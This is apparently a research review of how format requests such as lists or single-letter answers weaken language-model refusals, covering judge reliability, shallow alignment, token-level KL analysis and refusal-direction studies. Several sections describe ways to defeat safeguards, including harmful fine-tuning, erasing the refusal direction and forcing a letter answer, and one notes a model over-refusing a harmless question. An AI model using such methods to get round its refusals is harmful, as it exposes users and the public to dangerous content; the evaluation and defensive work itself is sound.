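Scoring by refusal phrases is less reliable when the answer is a list or a single letter. A scorer that looks for these phrases counts every answer without one as harmful. A single letter never contains such a phrase, so even the letter of a safe option counts as harmful. A list that opens with "I cannot recommend this" counts as a refusal, even if it then supplies everything the user asked for. A list of safer alternatives may count as harmful, even when the model is using it to decline the request. In a paired test, these errors fall mostly on one of the two wordings, so they do not cancel out when the tester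 subtracts one rate from the other.

Searching for harmful words instead is also unreliable, because refusals often contain them. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a 2026 paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, describes a detector that gives 30 points to a refusal containing "harmful", "illegal" and "address", but zero to a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words. With this detector, a model's harm score can fall after an attack succeeds, because the model stops refusing.

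Programs that extract a letter can also misread words as answers. One of Gringras's scripts accepted any standalone capital letter, including the pronoun "I". This produced a 48-point gap between two software frameworks, which shrank to 15 points once the script accepted only valid options. In a refusal test, the same script would have read "I cannot help with that" as a choice of option I. Even if a script accepts only valid letters, researchers have to decide how to count refusals, which have no valid letter. Gringras's main analysis counted unreadable answers as unsafe. That is reasonable for a bias test, but in a test of harmful requests it would count refusals as failures. Dropping unreadable answers would remove those refusals from the results.

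### How much depends on the judge

Scoring answers with a trained classifier or a model judge instead of keywords helps, but the results still depend on the judge. Wan and colleagues ran eight scoring methods on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under an automated attack. A human annotator found harmful content in 4.2 percent of one model's answers and 5.0 percent of the other's. The eight methods gave rates from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, and two of them disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One of the two, OpenAI's moderation tool, scores only the answer and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Without the question, a judge also cannot determine what the letter "B" stands for.

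The cutoff for counting a response as harmful also affects the measured rate. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale as harmful, one judge's rate was 4.6 percent. When they counted only scores of 5, it was 1.3 percent. That 3.3-point difference is larger than the average format inflation of 1.5 points that Xiao and colleagues measured for their standard list request.

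*HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for scoring methods, found that prompted model judges recognize refusals well but overrate the harm in answers that offer a step-by-step guide and then stop. List requests could plausibly produce more of these unfinished answers than plain requests do, which would add to the measured inflation.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on how format affects judges. They had a model rewrite each of 100 answers, half of them harmful, as a bullet list, a news report and a story. People labeled the rewritten answers almost exactly as they had labeled the originals. Four safety judges became slightly more accurate on the bullet lists, and none wrongly flagged more harmless answers. This eases the earlier worry that judges overrate the harm in neat lists. Stories were harder to judge, and the HarmBench classifier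 missed 36 percent of the harmful answers in that format, up from 12 percent.

Such errors can hide format inflation or even reverse it. If a share p of answers is harmful, and a judge misses a share m of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

measured rate = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true harmful-answer rate is 20 percent for plain requests and 30 percent for both list and story requests. These rates are invented, but the values of m and f in the table come from Eiras and colleagues.

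| Judge | Measured inflation, lists | Measured inflation, stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | +1.8 points | −6.2 points |
| ShieldGemma | +4.6 points | −6.2 points |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | +9.0 points | +13.2 points |
| WildGuard | +7.2 points | +1.4 points |

The true inflation is 10 points in every case. The HarmBench classifier misses most of it even for lists, where its accuracy improved, because it mislabels fewer harmless answers as harmful when they are lists than when they are in their original form. Each error rate is based on only 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, so these figures are too rough to use as corrections.

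Model judges that compare the quality of answers often favor formatting, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but GPT-4o may be an exception. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o chose the visibly formatted version in 53 percent of 30 pairs, close to the human average of 57 percent, while four other model judges chose it in 73 to 97 percent. GPT-4o was the main judge in the study of 36 models, so a bias toward formatting is a less likely explanation for that study's result.

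### Published tests of leading models

Published format tests lag behind the models now in use. The 36 models that Xiao and colleagues tested are no longer current, and Gringras tested more recent models, but the format test did not cover harmful requests. Software that forces an answer into a fixed structure can leave no room for a refusal. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness in 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Adding an explicit option to refuse greatly reduced the weakness in several of the most capable models.

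Developers publish their own safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 groups its harmful-request tests under headings for single harmful requests, single benign requests and longer conversations. Anthropic had used the same three categories in July to summarize its results for Claude Opus 5. No heading in the 5.1 card names a refusal test that varies the format, although the single requests may include some that ask for lists or code. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but an overall rate cannot show whether format contributed. Developers who need to know a current model's format inflation will probably have to measure it themselves.

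### Decisions for an evaluator

The baseline test format should be a plain request with an open-ended answer, and the other formats should be those that users ask for or that the product imposes. A multiple-choice test cannot replace the open-ended one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested two open models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and found that correct answers did not predict whether a model would refuse the open-ended version. The paper explains that the model commits to a letter before a refusal can form, and it recommends reporting an open-ended result next to any multiple-choice safety score.

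Wan and colleagues advise first deciding what the judge should count as harmful. That could be any answer that does what the user requested, or only an answer that could cause harm. A useless list of steps is harmful by the first definition but not the second. The evaluator should then check the judge against human labels in each format separately. If a judge misses about 10 percent of harmful answers, estimating that figure to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 harmful answers per format. When harmful answers are scarce, the evaluator can run several judges and read the answers that they don't all rate harmless. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight methods rated 918 of the 1,040 answers harmless. Reading only the other 122 would have caught at least 45 of the 48 answers that the annotator considered harmful.

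Detecting an inflation of 9 points takes about 140 harmful subjects. With three wordings of each and ten runs per wording, that makes about 4,200 answers, nearly as many as in Gringras's whole format experiment. If the budget is tight, it is better to drop a format than the plain request.

The results should give separate counts of refusals, partial answers, full answers, and unreadable or empty answers for each model and format. Unreadable answers alone can change the direction of a small effect. In one of Gringras's comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro lost 1.6 points with unreadable answers counted as unsafe but gained 0.6 with them left out. Counting only full answers can also miss most of the difference between two models. In Heverin's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave full harmful answers at nearly the same rate, 3.4 and 3.6 percent, but GPT-4.1 gave partial ones more often, 1.7 percent against 1.0.

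## Finding where in the answer the refusal is lost

A harmful-answer rate measures how often refusal fails, but not where in the answer it fails. A model might never begin to refuse, or it might begin to refuse and then supply the harmful content anyway. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can look for the point of failure directly, and research so far has mostly found it in the first few words.

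### Two openings compete for one position

The first token of an answer can begin either a refusal or a list. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one, so a request that makes "1." or "Here" more likely leaves less probability for the "I" that begins "I cannot".

The rest of the answer tends to follow whichever opening the model produces. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency autoregressive consistency. Under their strict definition, there is a position in each text after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, however small ε is. They tested base models, which have had pretraining but not refusal training, on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose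 sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off, for refusals and harmful answers alike. Lyu and colleagues note that values around 0.5 are high for prose, where many words could come next. The tendency is therefore strong, but well short of the near-certainty in the definition.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 how much a model's refusal depends on the first words of its answer. They used 330 harmful instructions, which Llama-2-7B-Chat had almost always answered with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They gave base models the same instructions along with the first words of a refusal, and let them write the rest. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

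| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The refusal-trained versions gave harmful answers in 0 and 2.1 percent of cases when no opening was supplied. A two-word opening therefore gave the base models most of the safety that refusal training provides, and a five-word opening gave them nearly all of it. This effect comes from pretraining text, in which people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do what they said they couldn't. Harmful content becomes likely once an answer has begun without a refusal.

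### Comparing two models token by token

To find where refusal training has changed a model, researchers compare the base version with the refusal-trained version at each position in an answer. Both versions receive the same request and the same answer so far, and each gives a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

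KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the refusal-trained model's probability for token v, and q(v) is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the trained model gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the base model.

As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary has only three entries: a refusal word, a list word and anything else.

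| Invented probabilities | Refusal word | List word | Anything else | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, base model | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | |
| First token, trained model | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.39 |
| Twentieth token of a list, base model | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | |
| Twentieth token of a list, trained model | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

Refusal training makes the model likely to refuse at the first token, where it would otherwise probably have started a list. Twenty tokens into a list, training has doubled the chance of a refusal word, but only from 1 to 2 percent, so the list will almost certainly continue.

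Qi and colleagues made this comparison for the Llama and Gemma pairs. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write harmful answers to the 330 instructions, then fed those answers to both models in each pair and calculated the divergence at every position. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Well into a harmful answer, the refusal-trained model predicted nearly the same next words as the model without refusal training. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow alignment.

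A low divergence late in the text is harmless if the two models are given a refusal, since both would go on refusing, but if they are given a harmful answer, it means that training has done little to stop them from continuing it. The average across all 330 instructions also can't show whether list requests differ from plain questions, so a tester would have to draw a separate curve for each format.

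The choice of formula matters less, though swapping p and q in the invented example changes the first token's value from 2.39 to 2.17. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the two directions. To separate the effect of a particular token from the effect of its position, it also takes the divergence on each common token and subtracts the average divergence at the positions where that token appears. Lists need this correction because "1." occurs mostly near the start of an answer, so a high divergence on it might only reflect its position. A large remainder after the subtraction would point to the list marker itself.

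### Why training changes mainly the first words

In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies refusals that people or other models have written. Qi and colleagues point out that nobody naturally writes an example that begins with a harmful answer and then refuses. So the model gets no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

Lyu and colleagues add that even within an ordinary refusal, training corrects the opening most. A model gives each possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the desired token's score with strength 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the strength is 0.98. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.99 because the refusal is already under way, the strength is only 0.01.

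Lyu and colleagues prove that supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO) both mainly change the early positions in the answer. The proof assumes that later tokens are already nearly certain when training starts and that each training step is small. The later tokens are still nearly certain after each step, so the next step barely changes them either.

The measured probabilities fit this assumption poorly. A later token with a probability of 0.5 still receives a correction of 0.5, and one refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long, so the later tokens together could receive more correction than the opening. Training on them may mostly teach the model how to phrase a refusal it has already started, which would leave its behavior inside a harmful answer unchanged. That would reconcile the theory with the curves, but the proof does not establish it.

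*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in how models read requests. When every training example starts its refusal with the same standard opening, the model first learns to respond to superficial formatting and trigger words such as "exploit". The loss then falls so low that little training signal remains for learning to recognize harmful intent. The paper offers this as an intuitive explanation of a pattern in its training runs and does not prove it. If it is right, a list request could weaken refusal just by changing the surface features that the model has learned to associate with refusal.

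Reinforcement learning produces the same result in a different way. The model learns only from the answers it samples, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it seldom writes a harmful beginning for training to penalize. The objective does not require this result, since its exact solution would multiply the odds of turning back to refusal at every position, even deep inside a harmful answer, provided that a late refusal earned the same reward as an early one.

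DPO usually uses stored pairs of answers, so the harmful answer is already in the data and the sampling argument does not apply. The argument about predictable later tokens still applies, because once a harmful answer is under way, its next words are also easy to predict.

Training that removes refusals also acts most strongly on the opening of the answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The losses and the resulting corrections were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. After six training steps, the harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

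A longer refusal at the start of an answer does not fully protect a model either. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text partway through a refusal can make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many words of refusal. They conclude that a model should be able to return to refusing from any point in an answer, and that training should not aim only for a longer refusal.

### Refusal openings in newer models

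Some of the stock phrases in the 2024 experiments have nearly disappeared. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the wording of the refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4 percent. A scorer that looks for apologies would miss nearly every refusal from these companies' newer models.

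The wording of refusals has also become less uniform. GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without a reason, and 72 percent of them were identical. Newer models usually explain why they refuse, and the explanation varies with the request.

Refusals still tend to be direct. Across the 16 models, 90 percent of refusals explicitly rejected the requested action, and only 3 percent put a substantive explanation before the first refusing phrase. The second figure is uncertain because two model judges agreed no more than chance would predict about which refusals had such an explanation. Switching on a model's reasoning mode changed the frequency of each feature by an average of only 2 percentage points. So most refusals probably still come near the start of the visible answer.

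Refusals with varied wording can also share a first token. "I can't", "I won't" and "I'm not going to" all begin with "I". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, presents evidence that this repetition makes refusal easier to remove by erasing the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing. Someone with access to the model's weights can do this to suppress refusals to many different requests at once.

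Labunets measures the variety of openings with a quantity called stable rank. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. In tests by Qi and colleagues, at least 96.1 percent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers began with "I", so the stable rank was at most 1.04. Labunets argues that when all the training refusals begin alike, they push the model's activations in nearly the same direction, so the model relies heavily on that direction to refuse and erasing it does more damage.

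To test this, Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different first tokens in the training refusals was 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16, depending on the version. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60 percent of the questions. Erasing the refusal direction reduced refusal less in versions trained with more varied openings.

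The result comes from one small model, and the attack requires changing the model's activations, which an ordinary list request can't do. Labunets also considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defense. Still, if a list request works partly by making one stock opening less likely, a model with several ways to begin a refusal might resist it better, which a format test could check.

Some developers may be training models to refuse in less varied ways. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a form of KL divergence because it drives a model toward "a single, explicit refusal mode". The formula penalizes the model for writing what a safer teacher model would not, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out some of the teacher's ways of refusing. A single mode can include more than one phrase, but developers who use this method should check how varied the first tokens of the model's refusals are.

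### When the model decides before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, so the first words a user sees are no longer the first words the model writes. The position that matters for refusal can therefore move. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. They compared each model before and after this training, using the same instructions. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision rather than at the first tokens, and faded during the reply.

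Ma and colleagues also showed that the decision controls the reply. When they replaced it with the opposite decision, the safety of the reply changed to match. Even before training, forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time. Removing the decision step hurt safety more than any other change they tested. The decision therefore plays the same role as "I cannot" did in the base models, but in a place where a list request does not compete with it directly. A format could still affect the assessment that leads to the decision, and Ma and colleagues designed their experiments around long conversations, not formats.

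*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on another method for training reasoning models, reports high divergence throughout the answer on safety data and low divergence on general data. Shallow alignment is therefore not inevitable. But high divergence shows only that the model's predictions have changed. Training that altered the tone of every sentence would also raise divergence throughout the answer, so a tester has to check the harmful-answer rate as well.

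### Models still register harm later in the answer

A model may detect that an answer is harmful and still continue it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) collected about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations and recorded models' internal states every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into each answer. They then trained a simple classifier on those states to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

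The classifier was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, across several families of models, when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's internal state there. It was consistently less accurate when they read the state at the last word of the answer so far. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the answer grew longer, the difference between harmful and harmless conversations became clearer at the marker but less clear at the last word.

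Zhang, Estornell and colleagues attribute this to refusal training. The marker comes immediately before the first word of every answer, so training has repeatedly linked harm to refusal there. The middle of an answer normally has no such marker, and the model keeps predicting the next word.

A classifier can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the classifier detects, and the harmful and harmless conversations may also have differed in topic or style. Inserting the marker partway through a harmful answer provides better evidence, because it often made the model refuse, although this worked less well for models with weaker safety training. A model that completes a harmful list may therefore still have detected the harm.

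### Grammar and the next list item

Grammar can delay a model's refusal even after the model has detected a harmful request. Anthropic's interpretability team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, answered a disguised harmful request. The model began to comply and refused only when it started a new sentence. Internal features associated with harmful requests had become active partway through the first sentence, but the pressure to finish that sentence grammatically favored continuing. At the sentence break, those features combined with others that mark a new sentence to make a contrasting word such as "However" more likely. The team's method did not capture the whole mechanism, part of which seemed to operate through the model's attention.

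Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results in which the same pressure favors refusal. Haiku began to refuse a harmless safety question, then finished the sentence by declining something harmful that the user had not asked for. When the researchers suppressed the features associated with refusing, the rest of the sentence correctly described the user's question instead. A refusal opening can therefore cause over-refusal, meaning refusal of a harmless request, just as a compliant opening can prolong a harmful answer.

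A list might make it harder for a model to switch to a refusal than prose does, but this is an inference, since Anthropic's analysis concerned sentences. After a full stop in prose, many words can come next, and "However" is an ordinary choice. The end of a list item is also a break, but after the third item of a numbered list, a new line and "4." are the expected continuation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a contrasting word are 1 to 20 at a sentence break and 1 to 500 at an item break, and that both are multiplied by 20 when the model registers harm. The chance of turning to a refusal is then 50 percent at the sentence break but only about 4 percent at the item break. A list has more breaks, which partly compensates. If each break were independent, ten item breaks would give a 32 percent chance of at least one turn to refusal, still below the 50 percent at a single sentence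 break.

Existing data give little support to the idea that formats weaken refusal mainly because their structure is predictable. If that were the main reason, code and lists should have the largest effects, and Lyu and colleagues cite program code as the standard example of text whose continuation is nearly fixed. In the controlled test by Xiao and colleagues, code and lists had the smallest effects, and Shakespearean English had by far the largest. Shakespearean style changes the wording of every sentence, including the one in which the model would refuse, so a stock opening such as "I cannot" may no longer fit. This suggests that the opening matters more than later structure, but the test can't settle the question because harmful-answer rates don't show where in each answer the refusal was lost.

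A developer with access to token probabilities can test whether the refusal is lost at the opening or later in the answer. To test the opening, the developer can send the same harmful subject as a plain request and as a list request, and compare how often the model starts to refuse within the first ten or so tokens. The first token alone is not enough, because "I" can also open a helpful answer and "Here" can open an explanation of why the model won't help. To test the rest of the answer, the developer can arrange the content of existing harmful answers both as a list and as prose, and measure the probability of a refusal at every item break and sentence break. Harmless answers in the same two forms would show how often contrasting words such as "however" normally appear at those breaks. If the list request makes a refusal opening less likely, competition between the list format and the refusal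 at the start is at least part of the problem. If refusal openings are equally likely for both requests but refusals are rarer at item breaks than at sentence breaks, the list structure is helping to keep the harmful answer going.

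## Finding what competes with refusal inside the model

Token probabilities can show where in an answer a refusal fails, but not what inside the model displaced it. A model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Qwen3-8B). At every layer the token has an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers that the next layer updates. Attention heads, small units within each layer, bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record these computations while the model processes a request, and can change them to see whether the model then refuses.

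### Attention to the format words

An attention head divides a total weight of one among the tokens so far and draws most of its information from those with the largest weights. Xiao and colleagues, who found format inflation in 32 of 36 models, also asked whether the models with more inflation gave more weight to format words. For every model except GPT-4o-mini, they combined the weights from all heads and layers just before the answer began and calculated

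attention difference = average weight on a format token − average weight on a token of the harmful subject

The prompt "Create a list of common houseplants" has four format words followed by two subject words. If each word is one token, and the format words get invented weights of 0.10, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.06 while the subject words get 0.05 and 0.07, the averages are 0.08 and 0.06, a difference of 0.02. Averaging keeps a long format phrase from scoring higher just because it has more tokens.

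Across models, the attention difference had a rank correlation of 0.456 with format inflation (p = 0.006). A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures. Mistral models generally had the highest attention difference and Gemma models the lowest, which matches their ranking on format inflation.

Xiao and colleagues observed the attention without changing it, so this doesn't show that attention to format words causes the inflation. One developer's weak refusal training could produce high inflation across a model family whose attention difference is high for other reasons. Format words also tend to come early in a request, and many models attend heavily to the earliest tokens, whatever they are. Xiao and colleagues also note the long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain what a model does.

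The correlation disappeared on two of the seven test sets, but this is weak evidence against it. Models refused nearly everything in XSTest, so their inflation hardly varied. On MedSafetyBench, the attention difference hardly varied, and its average was close to zero. A stronger test would reduce a single model's attention to the format words, reduce its attention to other words by the same amount as a control, and compare how often the model refuses.

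### How a demand for a single letter displaces refusal

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* comes closer to testing cause and effect. It compares how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B responded to the 3,668 WMDP questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity when they were posed as open questions and when they came with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Llama refused in about 10 percent of its open answers and Qwen in about 1 percent. In the multiple-choice version, both models nearly always gave a letter, even for questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten open runs.

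The study followed the choice of the next token through the layers with a tuned lens, which estimates what the model would write if it stopped at an earlier layer. For each layer, the lens learns a matrix A and a vector b that translate the activation h into the form that the last layer would produce:

lens probabilities = softmax(W × norm(A h + b))

Here W is the model's table for scoring tokens, norm is its final rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, as measured by KL divergence.

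| What the study measured | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely, multiple choice | layers 15–18 | layers 22–25 |
| Refusal token builds up, open question | layers 11–25 | layers 16–35 |
| Refusal direction is strongest | layer 11 | layer 16 |

The letter's probability rose steeply within a few layers, at the same depth whether or not the model had refused the open version. The refusal token, "I", became likely only gradually on open questions and stayed near zero in every layer on multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice result for "I" is weaker than it looks because the study trained a separate lens for each version, and a lens trained only on prompts that end in a letter is unlikely to give "I" much probability. The letter result is more reliable because no lens can pick out the correct letter unless the activations contain it.

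A second measurement compared activations with the refusal direction, which the study calculated by subtracting the average activation for requests the model answered from the average for requests it refused. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 11 of Llama, harmless requests scored 0.03 and plainly harmful ones 0.34. Open questions that the model mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12, about a quarter of the way up that range, while the same questions in multiple-choice form scored about 0.035, almost as low as harmless requests. In Qwen, both versions scored close to zero, and the comparison rested on only 67 refused questions.

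The order of the layers only partly fits the paper's explanation that the quick choice of a letter pre-empts refusal. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so choosing a letter in layers 15 to 18 cannot have lowered the similarity at layer 11. Either the choice begins before the lens can detect it, or the wording of the prompt weakens refusal first and the model then settles on a letter.

Changing the prompt gave the clearest result. On 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused when they were open-ended, the refusal token still had a probability of roughly 0.5 when the prompt included answer options but no instruction about how to answer. Adding a sentence that said the question was multiple-choice left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings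 of the instruction had the same effect anywhere in the prompt, and Qwen behaved the same way. Most of the drop in refusal therefore came from the format instruction rather than the options. Evaluations that compare multiple-choice and open-ended scores usually add the options and the instruction together.

The study then tried to reverse the effect inside the network. It ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each one directly raised the scores of the four letters, and switched off the top ten. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of the refusal token, "I", rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. These heads suppress refusal, but the recovery is small, and the correct letter remained by far the most likely answer. Some rise in "I" would be expected anyway, because any probability the letters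 lose must go to other tokens. A stricter test would check whether "I" gained more than other non-letter tokens did. In Qwen, the refusal token did not recover at all.

These tests also use the first token as a stand-in for refusal. The study checked this on open answers, where 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals began with "I", as did 1.7 percent of its other answers. Because refusals were rare, about 87 percent of the answers that began with "I" were refusals. For Qwen, which opened refusals with "I" or "As", only about 60 percent of the answers with those openings were refusals.

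A model can also open an answer like a refusal without going on to refuse. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B factual questions that it tended to answer wrongly and pushed its activations toward admitting ignorance. Most answers then opened like refusals, but only about a third went on to refuse. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations gave the same share. On harmful requests, a refusal opening seems more likely to lead to a refusal, as Qi and colleagues showed with base models, but a tester should still let the model finish some of its answers.

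### Why a letter is not a list

An instruction to answer with a single letter rules out a refusal, because "I cannot" would break the instruction no matter what the model has registered about the question. A request for a list doesn't forbid a refusal, so the fall from 0.5 to 0.05 probably overstates what an ordinary format request can do. This fits the small average effect of list requests in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

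The letter also ends the answer, whereas a model writing a list could still start refusing partway through. And a letter only selects from text the user has already supplied, while a harmful list requires the model to write the harmful content itself, which may give it more chances to refuse.

A developer could use the same method to test list-writing. They would take harmful subjects that the model usually refuses and compare plain requests with list requests, using one tuned lens trained on both. If list markers compete with refusal as letters do, the lens should show "1." or "Here" becoming likely as the refusal token becomes less likely. Switching off the heads that favor list markers should then restore complete refusals, while switching off random heads should not.

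### Whether refusing and formatting are one decision

A model that chooses between refusing and following a format should ignore the format when it refuses, while a model that makes the two choices separately can refuse in the requested format. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested which of these happens by placing example exchanges earlier in the conversation. Some examples contained harmless requests and others harmful ones, and the assistant answered them all. Every example answer opened with a neutral label in one version and with a phrase agreeing to help in another. The models then received 1,404 new harmful requests, each with two different sets of examples.

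Llama-3.1-8B copied the neutral label in 86.9 percent of its refusals and the agreeable phrase in 51.5 percent. Gemma-4-31B used the agreeable phrase in only 0.1 percent of its refusals, but in 52.1 percent of its harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B, which tends to give a standard refusal, also dropped the format when it refused. OLMo-3.1-32B behaved more like Llama but copied less.

Dai and Patel conclude that Llama handles format and compliance separately, while in Gemma refusal overrides any format learned from the examples. The idea that a refusal and a format compete for the first position in the answer also does not fully explain Llama's behavior. Llama refused after copying the label, so starting with a few words of formatting did not prevent refusal.

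Separate decisions can still influence each other. Llama and OLMo answered 9 to 16 percentage points more of the harmful requests when the agreeable phrase was added to the examples. Gemma answered 19 to 23 points fewer, perhaps because the phrase made it more cautious or did not match how it normally begins an answer.

Neither pattern is clearly safer. Xiao and colleagues found little format inflation in both Llama and Gemma models, although they tested earlier versions of Gemma. So a refusal written as a list doesn't mean the model is weak.

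A copied label constrains an answer much less than a list, which shapes the whole answer. The models also inferred the format from examples, whereas a user who wants a list normally asks for one. To test lists directly, a developer can collect a model's refusals of list requests and count how many are written as lists. A model that refuses only in prose may be choosing whether to refuse and which format to use in a single step, as Gemma seems to.

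### What preference optimization changed in OLMo

The developers of OLMo publish the model as it stood after each stage of training, so researchers can look for the stage at which refusal became less dependent on context. Dai and Patel did this by varying the number of harmless examples in the conversation. They fitted the results with

log-odds of a harmful answer = β₀ + β₁ log(h + 1) + β₂ log(b + 1)

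where h is the number of harmful examples and b the number of harmless ones. A positive β₂ means that being helpful with harmless requests spills over into answering harmful ones.

| OLMo-3.1-32B after | β₂ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | below 0.001 |
| Direct preference optimization | −0.011 | 0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning (final model) | −0.012 | 0.11 |

After supervised fine-tuning, going from no harmless examples to 32 multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.38 (33^0.092, using natural logarithms). A hypothetical model that answered 40 percent of harmful requests would then answer 48 percent. After preference optimization, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

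The spillover disappeared in the preference stage, but that stage changed both the method and the data, so either could be the cause. Harmless examples also had different effects on other models, making Llama and Gemma less likely to answer harmful requests and GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more likely.

Labunets examined the internals of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, at the same kinds of checkpoint. The base model rarely refused. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful test requests and already had a working refusal direction that closely matched the final model's. Erasing the direction reduced refusals much more at the later checkpoints, so the preference stage and later training may have made refusal depend more on the existing direction. Labunets warns that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one stage either.

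Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained each of three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and a form of preference optimization called ORPO. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 34.3 percent of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7 percent after fine-tuning on reasoning, and 1.2 percent after ORPO. Yet in all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning. Two models can thus have similar refusal directions but very different harmful-answer rates. The data may explain part of ORPO's advantage, because ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers and so used a different set of prompts.

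None of these comparisons varied the format. A more direct test would give each OLMo checkpoint a conversation full of harmless list requests, followed by a harmful one. Preference optimization might remove this spillover from harmless to harmful requests too, but Zhang and colleagues found that it also tends to strengthen the habit of writing lists, which could counteract that effect.

### Whether refusal is a single direction

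Measuring similarity to the refusal direction makes sense only if one direction captures most of what matters. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made that case with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at several positions at the end of the prompt. They kept the candidate direction r that worked best in tests on other requests. To erase it from an activation x, they removed the part of x that points along it:

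x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

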